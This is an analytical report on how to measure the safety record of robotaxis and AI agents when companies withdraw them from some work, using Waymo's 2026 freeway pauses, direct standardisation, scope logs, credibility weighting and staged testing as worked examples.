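Some of those safeguards are outside the model. In October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now included registration rules and deadlines compiled by Democracy Works with state and local election officials. Anthropic explained in an update on its own safeguards that Claude can look up recent election news only when web search is on. The same model can therefore give a current deadline in one product and an old one in another. An AI developer would need a separate rate for each interface, unlike a robotaxi company, which has only one fleet to describe.

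Tests with fixed questions make a scope cut easy to spot. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states in two languages, for a total of 2,400 responses, and recorded refusals separately from errors. If one of the models started refusing a tenth of these questions, repeating the test would show it. But the test doesn't reflect the mix of questions voters ask. The researchers chose the states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the models probably do better nationally.

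Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, argued that AI systems shouldn't supply basic facts at all unless they can get them right. That would be a large scope cut. Out of every 1,000 voting answers in the October sample, 59 could have misled a voter, for instance about the election date, and 861 had no outdated or inaccurate facts. If voters would otherwise have no answer, blocking all 1,000 answers would help if one misleading answer does more harm than about 15 correct ones do good. Many voters would instead look the rules up on an official website, which strengthens Gardner's case, but others would ask a chatbot that still answered.

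### What is harder than in driving

There are police reports, insurance claims and official mileage statistics for human drivers, but nobody records how often office workers delete the wrong folder or how many folders they delete correctly. Without a human harm rate for the 1,000 risky tasks in the example, it is hard to say whether the agent's 2% harm rate was bad. Returning the tasks to people would prevent 15 harms if people cause harm 0.5% of the time, but would add 20 if they cause harm 4% of the time. People may also give agents work they would never have done themselves, such as cleaning up 40,000 old emails, and this work has no human rate to measure.

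Usage data are mostly private. Lin and colleagues describe a tension between access and independence, because the company that runs a system usually has the most complete record of its exposure and failures and also the most to gain from a good result. They recommend openness about definitions and methods, outside audits and controlled access to data. Waymo publishes its miles and benchmarks, so anyone can redo its main comparison. For an agent, the equivalent would be to publish monthly counts of requests, completed tasks, refusals, handovers and harms for each type of task.

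Even one company's complete logs would not show what users do after a refusal. A robotaxi passenger can't get the car to use a closed freeway, but someone whose agent won't delete files can ask it to write a script that deletes them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 risky tasks in the example come back as requests for scripts, still with a 2% chance of harm. The agent now carries out 9,200 tasks, which lead to 13 harms, a rate of 0.14%. If users run the scripts on their own computers, the developer may never hear about the four harms the scripts cause, and would then report 0.10%.

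Suppose the people with the other 800 tasks switch to a competitor's agent that causes harm 3% of the time. That adds 24 harms and brings the total across both companies to 37, up from 29 before the cut. The first developer can't count those 24 harms, and the competitor has no reason to connect them with a feature that another company withdrew.

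## Recalculating the record for a fixed scope

An evaluator usually can't trace harm that has moved to another company or to human drivers. But anyone who has a system's events and exposure for each kind of work can remove the composition effect from its rate. Demographers do this when they compare death rates in an old country and a young one. They apply each country's death rates by age to the same standard population, and they call the method direct standardisation. For an AI system, a fixed workload takes the place of the standard population:

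fixed-scope rate = Σ *W*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Here *W*ᵢ is the share of stratum *i* in the fixed workload, and *r*ᵢ is the system's current event rate in that stratum. The human benchmark uses the same fixed weights, unlike Waymo's reweighted benchmark, which changes with where its cars drive.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Log every scope change with its dates.
2. Keep the events and exposure from before each cut.
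3. Divide the work into strata whose borders follow the cuts.
4. Choose a workload before seeing the new results, and weight each stratum's rate by its share of that workload.
5. Where a stratum has no current data, give a range instead of a guess.
6. Report the in-scope rate, the fixed-scope rate and coverage together.

### The scope log

Each entry in the log should give the work affected, the dates when the system stopped and resumed it, the reason, and whether the company or a regulator made the decision. Expansions belong in the log too, because they also change the mix. For Waymo's main flood and freeway restrictions in 2026, an outsider could fill in this much:

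| Work withdrawn | Stopped | Resumed | Missing from the public record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-speed roads likely to flood | April 20 | No date given | Which roads, and in what weather |
| Some freeway driving | On or after April 20 | No date given | Where the limits applied |
| All freeway driving | May 19 | June 25, with passengers from July 29 | Driverless freeway miles between those two dates |
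| All freeway driving | November 11 in California, by November 17 elsewhere | Still stopped at the end of November | Freeway miles before the ban |

Waymo could presumably fill the gaps from its own trip records.

The log should also note changes in what counts as an event, or the old events won't be comparable with the new ones. The federal crash-reporting order, for example, changed on June 16, 2025. According to Waymo's release notes, companies previously had to report any property damage. They can now leave out a crash without injuries if it caused less than $1,000 of damage, unless it involved only one vehicle or their own car hit the other one. A light bump from behind therefore counted in May 2025 but might not count in July. This change would lower the total number of reported crashes even if driving stayed the same. Waymo expects no such effect on its counts of injury and airbag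 crashes.

Companies also correct their own data. In October 2024 Waymo added six older crashes to its injury count, mostly because it decided to include reported injuries of unknown severity. Someone who subtracted the previous total from the new one would have assigned all six to July 2024, the only month the release added. Waymo's crash file gives the date of each crash, so an evaluator can avoid this error by using the latest file to count crashes by date.

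### Choosing strata and weights

At any given time, each stratum should lie entirely inside or entirely outside the operating scope. Waymo's map cells would work as strata if Waymo closed a district, but not if it paused freeway driving, because one cell can contain both a freeway and the streets beside it.

Splitting the work more finely than the scope cuts require doesn't help. Two road types, two kinds of weather and 20 districts already make 80 strata, and most of them would have no serious crashes. An evaluator can start with the borders in the scope log and add others only where there is good reason to think the mix of work has shifted.

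The mix of easy and hard miles in the fixed workload can determine whether the system appears safer than human drivers. Before its repair, the system in the driving example had 0.5 crashes per million easy miles and 4.0 per million hard miles, against 1.0 and 2.0 for human drivers. With 20% hard miles, both have 1.2 crashes per million miles. With 10%, the system has 23% fewer crashes than people, and with 30% it has 19% more. A company that chose the share after seeing the rates could therefore choose one that favored its system.

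The mix of trips from the last full year before the cut is a natural choice, because the company already has the figures and can't adjust them to suit later results. A city might prefer the mix its residents request. Either will go out of date as the service grows, because a workload from five cities is a poor guide to a service in 20. Statistical agencies have the same problem with price indexes, so they update the basket of goods from time to time. An evaluator who changes the workload should also recalculate the earlier years, so that the change itself doesn't cause a jump in the rate.

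### One crash in a million hard miles

Suppose the company repairs its software and returns to half of its hard miles. Over the next year, the system drives 8 million easy miles with four crashes and 1 million hard miles with one. The original workload was 80% easy and 20% hard:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6

That is half the human rate of 1.2. But one crash is very little evidence. The 95% Poisson interval for the hard stratum runs from 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles, so the fixed-scope rate could be anywhere from

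0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.4

to

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5.6 = 1.5

The upper end is above the human rate, so the record doesn't show that the system is safer than people over the original workload, although it probably is.

This calculation treats the easy-mile rate of 0.5 as exact, but that rate is based on four crashes. A standard method for weighted Poisson rates, which allows for chance in both strata, gives an interval of about 0.2 to 1.6. Treating the easy-mile rate as exact would hardly matter for a service with hundreds of millions of easy miles.

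If the easy rate is known, the whole interval falls below 1.2 once the upper limit for hard miles is below 4.0, which would take 1.4 million hard miles with only one crash. The system could still crash nearly twice as often as people on hard miles, offset by its lower crash rate on easy miles. Showing that it was safer than people on hard miles too would take about 2.8 million hard miles with only one crash.

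The fixed-scope rate can also mislead because the company chose which hard miles to bring back. Suppose that half of the original hard miles were in a chaotic downtown, where the unrepaired system had 7.0 crashes per million miles, and half were on hilly roads, where it had 1.0. The average was 4.0, as before. If the company returned only to the hilly roads and the repair did nothing, the expected result would be one crash in 1 million hard miles. The fixed-scope rate would again come out at 0.6, but it would be wrong because it applies the hilly-road rate to the downtown miles. The partial return is itself a scope change, so the evaluator has to split the hard stratum into downtown and hilly roads.

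A full report on the example's three years would look like this, assuming that people want 10 million miles of travel each year and that the 1 million hard miles are typical of hard miles.

| | Before the cut | After the cut | After the partial return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miles and crashes | 10 million, 12 crashes | 8 million, 4 crashes | 9 million, 5 crashes |
| In-scope rate | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
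| Human rate on the same miles | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.11 |
| Fixed-scope rate | 1.2 | At least 0.4 | 0.6 (0.4 to 1.5) |
| Human rate over the fixed workload | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Coverage shows the repaired system has taken on more of the work, and the fixed-scope rate shows it is probably doing the whole job better than it did before the cut. But the in-scope rate rises from 0.5 to 0.56 in the last year, so someone who followed only that figure would think the system had become worse.

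### A stratum with no miles

In the year after the cut, the system drove no hard miles. If *h* is the unknown rate on them, the fixed-scope rate is

0.4 + 0.2*h*

Since *h* can't be negative, the total is at least 0.4. It has no upper limit without a further assumption, because a car can in principle crash any number of times per million miles.

An AI agent's overall harm rate has an upper limit, because no more than 100% of its tasks can cause harm. The agent that lost its deletion and payment rights caused harm in 0.1% of its routine tasks, which were 90% of the original workload. If nothing is known about the other 10%, its overall rate is somewhere between 0.09% and 10.09%, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

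An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that the withdrawn work would have gone no worse than before, as long as the report states this assumption. The agent's rate is then between 0.09% and 0.29%, and the car's is between 0.4 and 1.2. But if the old rate of 4.0 came from only eight crashes, its interval runs from 1.7 to 7.9, which raises the car's upper limit to 2.0.

It can be more useful to ask how high *h*, the rate in the missing stratum, would have to be to change the conclusion. The car's overall rate equals the human rate of 1.2 when *h* is 4.0, which was the rate in that stratum before the repair. Someone who is confident that the repair helped can therefore conclude that the system is now somewhat safer than people over the whole workload, but someone who doubts the repair has no basis for that conclusion.

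Inverse-probability weighting, a common method for correcting unrepresentative data, can correct the record only if the company still drives some of its old hard miles. The method weights each observation by one divided by its chance of appearing in the data. If the company still drove a quarter of those miles, each of them would count four times. But if it drives none, the chance is zero and the weight is undefined.

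If the file contains no hard miles, a computer program may not report an error, because it adds up the remaining data and never tries to divide by zero. Dividing the four crashes by the full workload of 10 million miles gives 0.4 crashes per million miles, which assumes the hard miles had no crashes. Dividing by the 8 million miles in the data gives 0.5, which assumes the hard miles were as safe as the easy ones.

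Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which requires that every kind of work in the target have some chance of appearing in the data. A complete cut violates it by design. A very small amount of exposure meets the condition but doesn't help much. If 100,000 hard miles stand in for 2 million, each crash in them counts as 20, so a single crash raises the fixed-scope rate from 0.4 to 2.4.

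A statistical model can also extrapolate from easy miles to hard ones, using variables such as traffic or speed. The result depends on the assumption that the system fails in the same way on both, which is the assumption most in doubt after the scope has been narrowed because of failures.

### Reusing old rates after a software change

If the software hasn't changed since the cut, the old hard-mile rate is still the best available estimate, though it is probably somewhat too high because the company made the cut after a bad period. An update to the passenger screen gives no reason to discard the old rate, but a new release of the system that plans the car's path does, because the old rate measured how a different system drove.

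The most common case, and the most awkward, is a repair aimed at the failure. After such a repair, the old failure rate no longer estimates the current one, but it can serve as an upper limit if the repair is unlikely to have made things worse. That assumption isn't always safe, since a car that brakes harder for possible obstacles may hit fewer of them but get hit from behind more often.

The strata still in scope provide a partial check on the old hard-mile rate. If the easy-mile rate changes sharply after an update, the update affected general driving, so the old hard-mile rate may no longer hold. An unchanged easy-mile rate only weakly supports reusing the old hard-mile rate, because a repair for work zones might not affect driving on streets without them. An evaluator who reuses an old rate should label it as old and also show the result without it.

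### Borrowing from similar places

Insurers have to set prices for new risks with little or no history, and they often use credibility weighting, a close relative of Hauer's correction. The estimate for a place combines its own rate with the average elsewhere:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate, where *Z* = *E* ÷ (*E* + *K*)

*E* is the exposure in that place, and *K* is the amount of exposure at which the place's own record gets half the weight. *K* is large if results within each place fluctuate a lot, and small if the underlying results differ a lot between places.

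In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes in the federal reports from June 2025 to April 2026. Jang estimated the exposure, about 116 million driverless miles, from Waymo's published totals.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Weight on own rate (*Z*) | Combined estimate |
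| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The rates are much higher than Waymo's injury rates because they include crashes in which nobody was hurt. The weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles. If the same *K* applied to a district that had just reopened, its first million miles would get less than 2% of the weight, and results from elsewhere would get the rest.

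These weights depend heavily on how one measures random fluctuation. Jang estimated it from the differences between quarters and software versions within each city. If the counts had only Poisson variation, Jang's formula for that case would give Austin's own record about 90% of the weight instead of 12%.

The mileage is also a rough estimate. Jang divided the miles among the cities by their shares of Waymo's lifetime mileage, which undercounts miles in newer cities. This method gives Austin 7.3 million miles for those 11 months, but Waymo's totals imply about 10 million there in the first half of 2026 alone, so Austin's actual crash rate is probably well below 10.15.

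Jang then tried to borrow more from similar cities than from dissimilar ones. A neural network compared 5,239 map cells in seven cities by their roads, population, land use and past fatal crashes, and learned to place cells with similar human crash rates close together. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston's similarity to San Francisco was 0.87 and Austin's similarity to Phoenix was 0.91.

To test the idea, Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Jang scored the predictions by log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better. A single rate for all cities scored −133. A model that let cities differ but treated them as equally similar scored −28, and the model with learned similarity scored −30, so the similarity measure brought no visible benefit. Jang's simulations suggest that, if the learned measure is right, a test would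 need about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over a cruder measure.

Jang describes the result as a decisive win over "no pooling", but the model that lost by a wide margin used one rate for every city, which is complete pooling. The test shows that Waymo's crash rate differs between cities, but not that borrowing data from other cities gives a better estimate than a city's own record, for cities that have one.

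A more serious problem is that the forecasts for new cities are far below the lowest rate in the four existing cities. Jang's median forecasts for Miami, Denver and Boston are 0.68, 0.98 and 1.18 crashes per million miles, probably because the forecasting formula leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes multiplies the rate by about six, and including this effect would raise the forecasts to roughly 4 to 7. That factor of six may not reflect a real difference between versions, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many miles each version drove, and a version with few crashes may have driven very little.

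Whether borrowing works after a scope cut depends on why the company made the cut. If it closed an ordinary district after an unlucky quarter, the average of similar districts is a good estimate for that district. If it left freeways because its cars misread work zones, the average of the roads it kept would hide that problem. Jang acknowledges that the similarity measure may miss failures around construction zones because it is based on human crashes. Credibility weighting is safest for withdrawn work when it borrows from work of the same kind, such as freeway driving in another city, but a company that has stopped all freeway driving has no such data to borrow.

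### What outsiders can reconstruct

To recalculate the record properly, an evaluator needs the date, place, conditions and software version for every event, the exposure broken down in the same way, the scope log, and a count of the requests the system turned down. The company probably has most of this data, but outsiders have only parts of it.

The federal crash reports don't include mileage or a history of scope changes. Teoh and colleagues, the insurance institute researchers who studied Waymo's crashes, recommend that companies report mileage by month and location, and separately for driverless and supervised operation. Monthly figures would make it much easier to examine the weeks around a cut in scope. But the recommendation doesn't mention road type or weather, so the freeway pauses would still be hard to isolate.

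Waymo already publishes more data than anyone requires. Its mileage files are cumulative and the old releases stay online, so subtracting one file from the next gives the miles driven in each map cell between releases. If a cell's total stops growing, the cars have stopped going there, so an outsider could find a district that Waymo closed without announcing it. A pause of a few weeks, however, would only lower the cell's mileage for that period, and the data dictionary in Waymo's September 2025 release notes lists no breakdown by road type, hour or software version.

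California recently began requiring commercial services to report their mileage. In September 2025, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority complained in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* that companies with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, had no duty to report any data to California's DMV. The Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, did collect mileage and collision data, but companies had asked for confidentiality, and the first reports under its new rules were heavily redacted.

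The California DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. Its *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules for commercial service, requires companies to report every quarter how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode on public roads. Companies use the DMV's *Vehicle Miles Traveled Reporting Template*, which has fields for the permit type, vehicle identification number, range of months and mileage, but none for city, road type, weather or software version. An earlier bill in the California Legislature would have added the county and municipality.

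If the DMV publishes the new figures, outsiders will be able to calculate an overall crash rate for every company with a permit, which they could previously do only for Waymo. The figures won't reveal a composition effect, however. For example, a report covering November 2026 will show how far each Waymo drove, but not how much of that distance was on freeways before the ban.

The rules create part of a scope log. When a company applies for a permit, it has to tell local authorities which public roads its cars will use, on which days and at what times, and send the DMV a copy. It also needs approval before it adds a type of road or a new area, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or removes a restriction such as a weather limit. These expansions leave a dated record, as do any restrictions the DMV itself imposes. The DMV also receives a copy of any federal defect report on the day the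 company files it.

Permit records may not show when a company voluntarily narrows its operating scope. A company needs an amended permit to change its permitted days or hours, but giving up a road type or an area isn't on the list of changes that require one. When Waymo stopped using freeways in May, its permission to use them could stay unchanged. The department can demand details of an incident, including the software version, but a quiet withdrawal doesn't trigger such a request.

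More detailed reporting also takes companies time. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) records that the department had proposed that makers of heavy trucks list every route and local road they would use, but dropped the idea after objections that the list would be burdensome to maintain. A log of withdrawals would be much shorter, so this objection is weaker against it.

Under SFCTA's framework, a company would test with safety drivers, then start driverless service with a small fleet on quiet streets. It would earn access to busier areas, longer hours and freeways in stages, and poor results could send it back a stage. Each company would publish its miles driven and the rates at which its vehicles crashed, made unplanned stops and obstructed emergency crews. The stages would also serve as a public log of each company's operating scope.

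SFCTA's framework uses the same crash thresholds at every stage, although the driving becomes harder. A company sent back to quiet streets could meet the threshold partly because the streets are quiet, and then qualify to advance again. In SFCTA's simulated example, a company has one minor crash in its first 309,000 driverless miles and fails the threshold. It later passes because it has driven 1.3 million miles without another. SFCTA says the framework is meant to manage risk, not to prove safety, and it looks like a sensible way to limit early damage. But a regulator who wanted to know whether the company had improved would still need crash rates for each stratum.

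Developers of other kinds of AI have to report less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Each report must give the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires the reports to include the number of users, requests or tasks, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Both laws also cover only grave events, such as a loss of control that injures someone. They would not normally cover an agent that deletes a customer's database.

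SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new model's intended uses and general restrictions when it releases the model. This disclosure could be the first entry in a scope log, but if the developer withdraws a tool three months later, it doesn't have to disclose the change unless it also releases a substantially modified model.

### The evaluation contract

In September 2026 Lin and colleagues proposed that evaluators write down the assumptions behind a comparison before they use operational data to support it. They call this an evaluation contract, though it is a specification and not an agreement between parties. It has five requirements:

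- define the capability and check that the measured outcome represents it
- specify the exposure
- define the conditions and scope to which the claim applies
- document how events enter the data and how people classify them
- settle who has access to the data, how to construct the comparison, and how independent the evaluation is

Lin and colleagues' most useful recommendation is that evaluators begin with the claim and then ask what data it needs, instead of starting from whatever data a company publishes. An evaluator who did this for "safer than last year" would have to ask, before calculating anything, whether the system still does the same work as last year.

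The third requirement would prevent the crudest error in the driving example, comparing the new rate of 0.5 with the old human benchmark of 1.2. The contract is weaker when the scope changes over time, because it requires a defined scope but not a dated history of it. A company could define its scope as "the roads where our service operates", meet all five requirements every year, and never mention that those roads had changed. The contract also has no method for calculating a rate when the system no longer does part of the work. Lin and colleagues describe the proposal as conceptual and leave the practical protocols to later work.

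It would fit this problem if it also had a scope log, a workload fixed in advance, and a rule for strata without current data. The AI agent's developer would state at launch that deletions and payments make up 10% of the expected tasks. After withdrawing them, the developer would report harm in 0.10% of the remaining tasks, coverage of 90%, and a fixed-scope rate between 0.09% and 0.29%, on the stated assumption that the withdrawn tasks would have gone no worse than before.

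## Testing the withdrawn work before it returns

A developer that has withdrawn its system from some work has no current event rate for that work, and reweighting can't create one. The developer has to collect new evidence, preferably without exposing the public to the fault that prompted the withdrawal. It can simulate the work, run the software while a person drives, let the system act under supervision, or bring the work back in small stages.

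### Simulation

A simulator can test repaired software on a closed freeway lane thousands of times in a night, with rain, missing cones or a truck blocking the view. This gives a failure rate for each simulated situation. To turn that into a rate per mile, the company also needs to know how often its cars will meet each situation on the road.

The simulated car also has to behave like the real one. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company uses a closed test course to check its simulator's assumptions, such as how the car responds to hard braking. Waymo wrote that it could not determine whether a system was ready from simulation or driving alone.

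Recorded failures are the obvious test cases, but engineers have usually already used them to design the repair. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) replayed events from Waymo's 2019 test drives with the software that had been running at the time, because newer versions had already benefited from those events and could have looked misleadingly good. A company testing a repair has to use the new software, so it should keep some recorded failures away from the engineers, or test on road closures recorded after the repair was finished.

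The mix of test cases matters as much as their number. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example with 3,000 tests of five kinds and no failures. If real use has the same mix as the tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. But the rarest kind had only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real use, the upper limit for the whole system rises to 4%, because six tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 39% on that kind.

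A company that returns to freeways after months on city streets changes its mix of driving in this way. In the example, though, it takes only 300 more failure-free tests of the rare kind to bring the limit, calculated by the same method, back to about 0.1%.

### Running the software without letting it act

A person can also drive the car on a freeway while the software processes the same sensor data and records what it would have done, so the software's mistakes can't hurt anyone.

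This works best for testing what the software recognises. After the driver has passed a closed lane, the company can check whether the software noticed the closure. Decisions are harder to test. If the software would have steered between the cones and the driver didn't, the rest of the recording shows traffic reacting to a car in a different lane, so the company has to reconstruct what would have happened.

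*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a monitor that can override a car's driving software. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, this doesn't show that braking was necessary.

Salako and Muhammad also explain why the log has to record the type of each mistake. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that just lists four errors would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. They found that an assessor who uses such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious.

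The driver is another source of bias. A careful driver who sees roadworks ahead may change lanes half a mile early, so the car never reaches the spot where the software would have failed.

### Supervised miles and the crashes that supervisors prevent

With a trained supervisor behind the wheel, the software drives and its decisions have real consequences. The supervisor can take over, which makes testing safer but also makes the record harder to interpret.

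Schwall and colleagues published a list of every contact, even trivial ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, that Waymo's cars had in 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. Whenever a supervisor had taken over, Waymo simulated the next few seconds as if the software had kept control. If the simulated car's path overlapped with another road user's, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved.

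More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest brought the total to 47 events, 29 of which (62%) had simulated outcomes. Two of those 29 were real contacts that would have been somewhat worse without the supervisors. The supervisors prevented the other 27 outright, or 57% of the total.

The supervised cars had 19 actual contacts, or 3.1 per million miles, excluding the one contact involving a driverless car. Adding the 27 prevented contacts raises the rate to 7.5. Counting only the actual contacts would have underestimated the software's contact rate by more than half.

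The same error could make a failed repair look like a success. In the driving example, the unrepaired system had 4.0 crashes per million hard miles without supervision, and human drivers had 2.0. If supervisors prevented the same share of crashes as Waymo's did, the system would have about 1.7 under supervision and would seem safer than human drivers.

Supervised miles can therefore fill the gap in a fixed-scope calculation only if the evaluator also counts the prevented crashes, and the report should still list those miles separately from driverless miles. Simulation may overcount or undercount the prevented crashes. One of Waymo's simulated crashes assumes that a driver coming the wrong way at night, who seemed impaired or exhausted, would have continued straight. In other cases the simulation found no contact, but a distracted driver might have caused a collision.

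Later driverless results can test these predictions. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, Waymo should have had about 0.5 contacts in its 65,000 driverless miles, and it had one. This result is consistent with that rate, but also with many others.

Schwall and colleagues also warn against treating the supervisors as typical drivers. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness, and their only job was to watch the road and the car. Their success at preventing crashes is weak evidence of how an ordinary driver would have done.

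Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, advise against using the number of takeovers as a measure of safety, so counting them is a poor substitute for the simulation, even though they are far more common than crashes. Supervisors take over when a ride is only uncomfortable, and they miss some dangers that happen to end well. As the software improves, they may trust it more and react less often, so takeovers can fall faster than the danger does. A company judged by its takeover rate also has a reason to discourage takeovers.

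### Thirty million clean miles

If the cars drive *n* miles of the withdrawn work without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3 ÷ *n* per mile. RAND used the same relationship for road deaths, but solved for the number of miles needed to demonstrate a given rate.

To show that its rate of serious-injury crashes is below 0.1 per million miles, a company needs to drive 30 million miles without one. That rate is about half the human rate on the streets where Waymo drives, so it is a reasonable target. A hundred test cars driving 200 miles a day each would need more than four years to cover that distance. The 6.1 million supervised miles included no crash, real or simulated, in which Waymo expected severe injuries, but the upper limit on the rate of such crashes was still about 0.5 per million miles.

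Companies therefore look for events that happen more often than serious crashes, such as near-misses and broken traffic rules. Waymo's entries into closed lanes are an example. To show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 10,000 freeway work zones, the company would need 30,000 passes without a wrong entry, which a large fleet could probably complete in months.

A lower rate of closed-lane entries is good in itself, but it measures crash risk only if the share of entries that end in a crash stays about the same. Suppose cars enter closed lanes 100 times a year and 1% of those entries end in a crash. A repair then halves the entries but mainly removes the slow, harmless ones, so 3% of the rest end in a crash. Expected crashes rise from 1 to 1.5 a year.

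An evaluator can validate a substitute measure for crashes by checking whether it predicted later crashes across different places and software versions. For closed lanes, there are almost no crashes to check against. None of Waymo's 24 entries into closed lanes led to a collision, but the share of entries that end in a crash could still be up to about 12%, or higher because the entries came in clusters.

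In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call the link between such early indicators and actual safety the major concern at this stage.

### After a failure and a repair

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines a similar problem, the testing of a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was 99% confidence that the system would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. A tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate needs 4,602 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure to reach that target.

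If the system fails during the test, engineers have to fix the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and start the test again. This is less strict than it seems, because it discards the failure along with the earlier successes, and a developer who keeps restarting the same test will eventually pass it by luck.

Littlewood and Wright instead kept the failure in the calculation. They also proposed a stricter rule, which requires 99% confidence that the system will handle the next 46 emergencies correctly. A system with no failures must pass 4,602 tests under either rule.

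| First failure on test number | Further clean tests if the count restarts | If the failure stays in the count | Under the stricter rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

An early failure makes the next test longer, because it suggests that the system is poor. Under the stricter rule every failure does.

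The same method works for miles. A company that wants 95% confidence that its event rate is below 0.1 per million miles needs 30 million miles without an event. If it has one event after 10 million miles, it needs about 37 million more without another.

The rules give no credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much of the total risk came from the fault that engineers removed, and it may have been very little. But they admit that their calculation is not cautious enough, because it doesn't allow for a repair that makes the system worse. A company that has traced its failures to one well-understood cause could reasonably ask for a shorter test, but it should have to explain why.

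### Carrying confidence over from other roads

Waymo had a long record on city streets when it returned to freeways. Such a record helps only if one is sure enough that the new work is no more dangerous than the old.

Zhao and colleagues considered a car that moves from one city to another. An assessor wants 95% confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than human drivers', and is already 90% sure that it is a hundred times lower. In the first city, 69 million miles without a death are enough to reach that confidence.

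| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further miles needed there without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is odd, because the second city needs more driving than the first did. This happens because the assessor started with a strong belief about the car's safety in the first city but has only a weaker belief about the second, that the car is probably no less safe there, and the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor hasn't specified.

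Returning to withdrawn work usually means moving from easier work to harder, which is the wrong direction for this method. If the assessor sees at most a 10% chance that the new work is no more dangerous, the method can't support any confidence in the target, however many failure-free miles there are. The assessor has to start again with evidence about the withdrawn work itself.

Old evidence loses much of its value even when conditions get easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. There, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones.

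These results depend on the assessor's starting beliefs, and better-founded beliefs would give different numbers. Still, the results show that 200 million good miles on streets need not count for much on freeways.

### Returning in stages

A company can't drive 30 million test miles every time it brings work back, but it can start on a small scale and expand as clean driving accumulates. This limits the damage if the repair has failed.

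Bishop and colleagues calculated how fast such an expansion can go. Someone who is about 92% sure that a system has no dangerous faults can, after a period without accidents, be 95% confident that a further period five times as long will also have none. If the fleet grows at a steady rate from zero, that further period shrinks to about one and a half times the first, because a larger fleet drives the same number of miles sooner. A company that wants to keep its risk constant therefore has to limit fleet growth in advance.

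After a failure, 92% confidence that the fault is gone would be hard to justify. At 50% confidence, the same method supports an extension of only a fifth of the failure-free period, so 100 such days with a constant fleet would justify 20 more.

A stage can also be too short to reveal a failed repair. Suppose the repair did nothing and the cars still wrongly enter one freeway work zone in 2,000. A stage that covers 1,000 work zones has a 61% chance of ending without a wrongful entry. With 6,000 work zones, the chance falls to 5%.

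Before a stage starts, the company should decide how many work zones it has to cover and how many entries will end it. Otherwise the company can extend a stage that is going badly or cut short one that is going well. It also has to keep the mix of roads and weather realistic, because a stage on quiet freeways in dry weeks includes few of the conditions that caused the trouble.

### What Waymo disclosed about its freeway tests

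When Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its *Taking riders further safely with freeways* (2025) cited "millions of miles logged on freeways" with employees and guests in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, along with other tests and preparations, but gave no event rates. If Waymo had logged 3 million miles without a closed-lane entry, the true rate could still have been one per million miles, high enough that a large fleet would soon have one.

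Waymo's recall filings show that after the May pause, its Safety Board asked on June 1 for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones. The board reviewed that information on June 8 and decided on a recall. Waymo started returning to freeways nine days after it began installing the new software. It may have tested the software for weeks before that, but the filings don't mention any tests.

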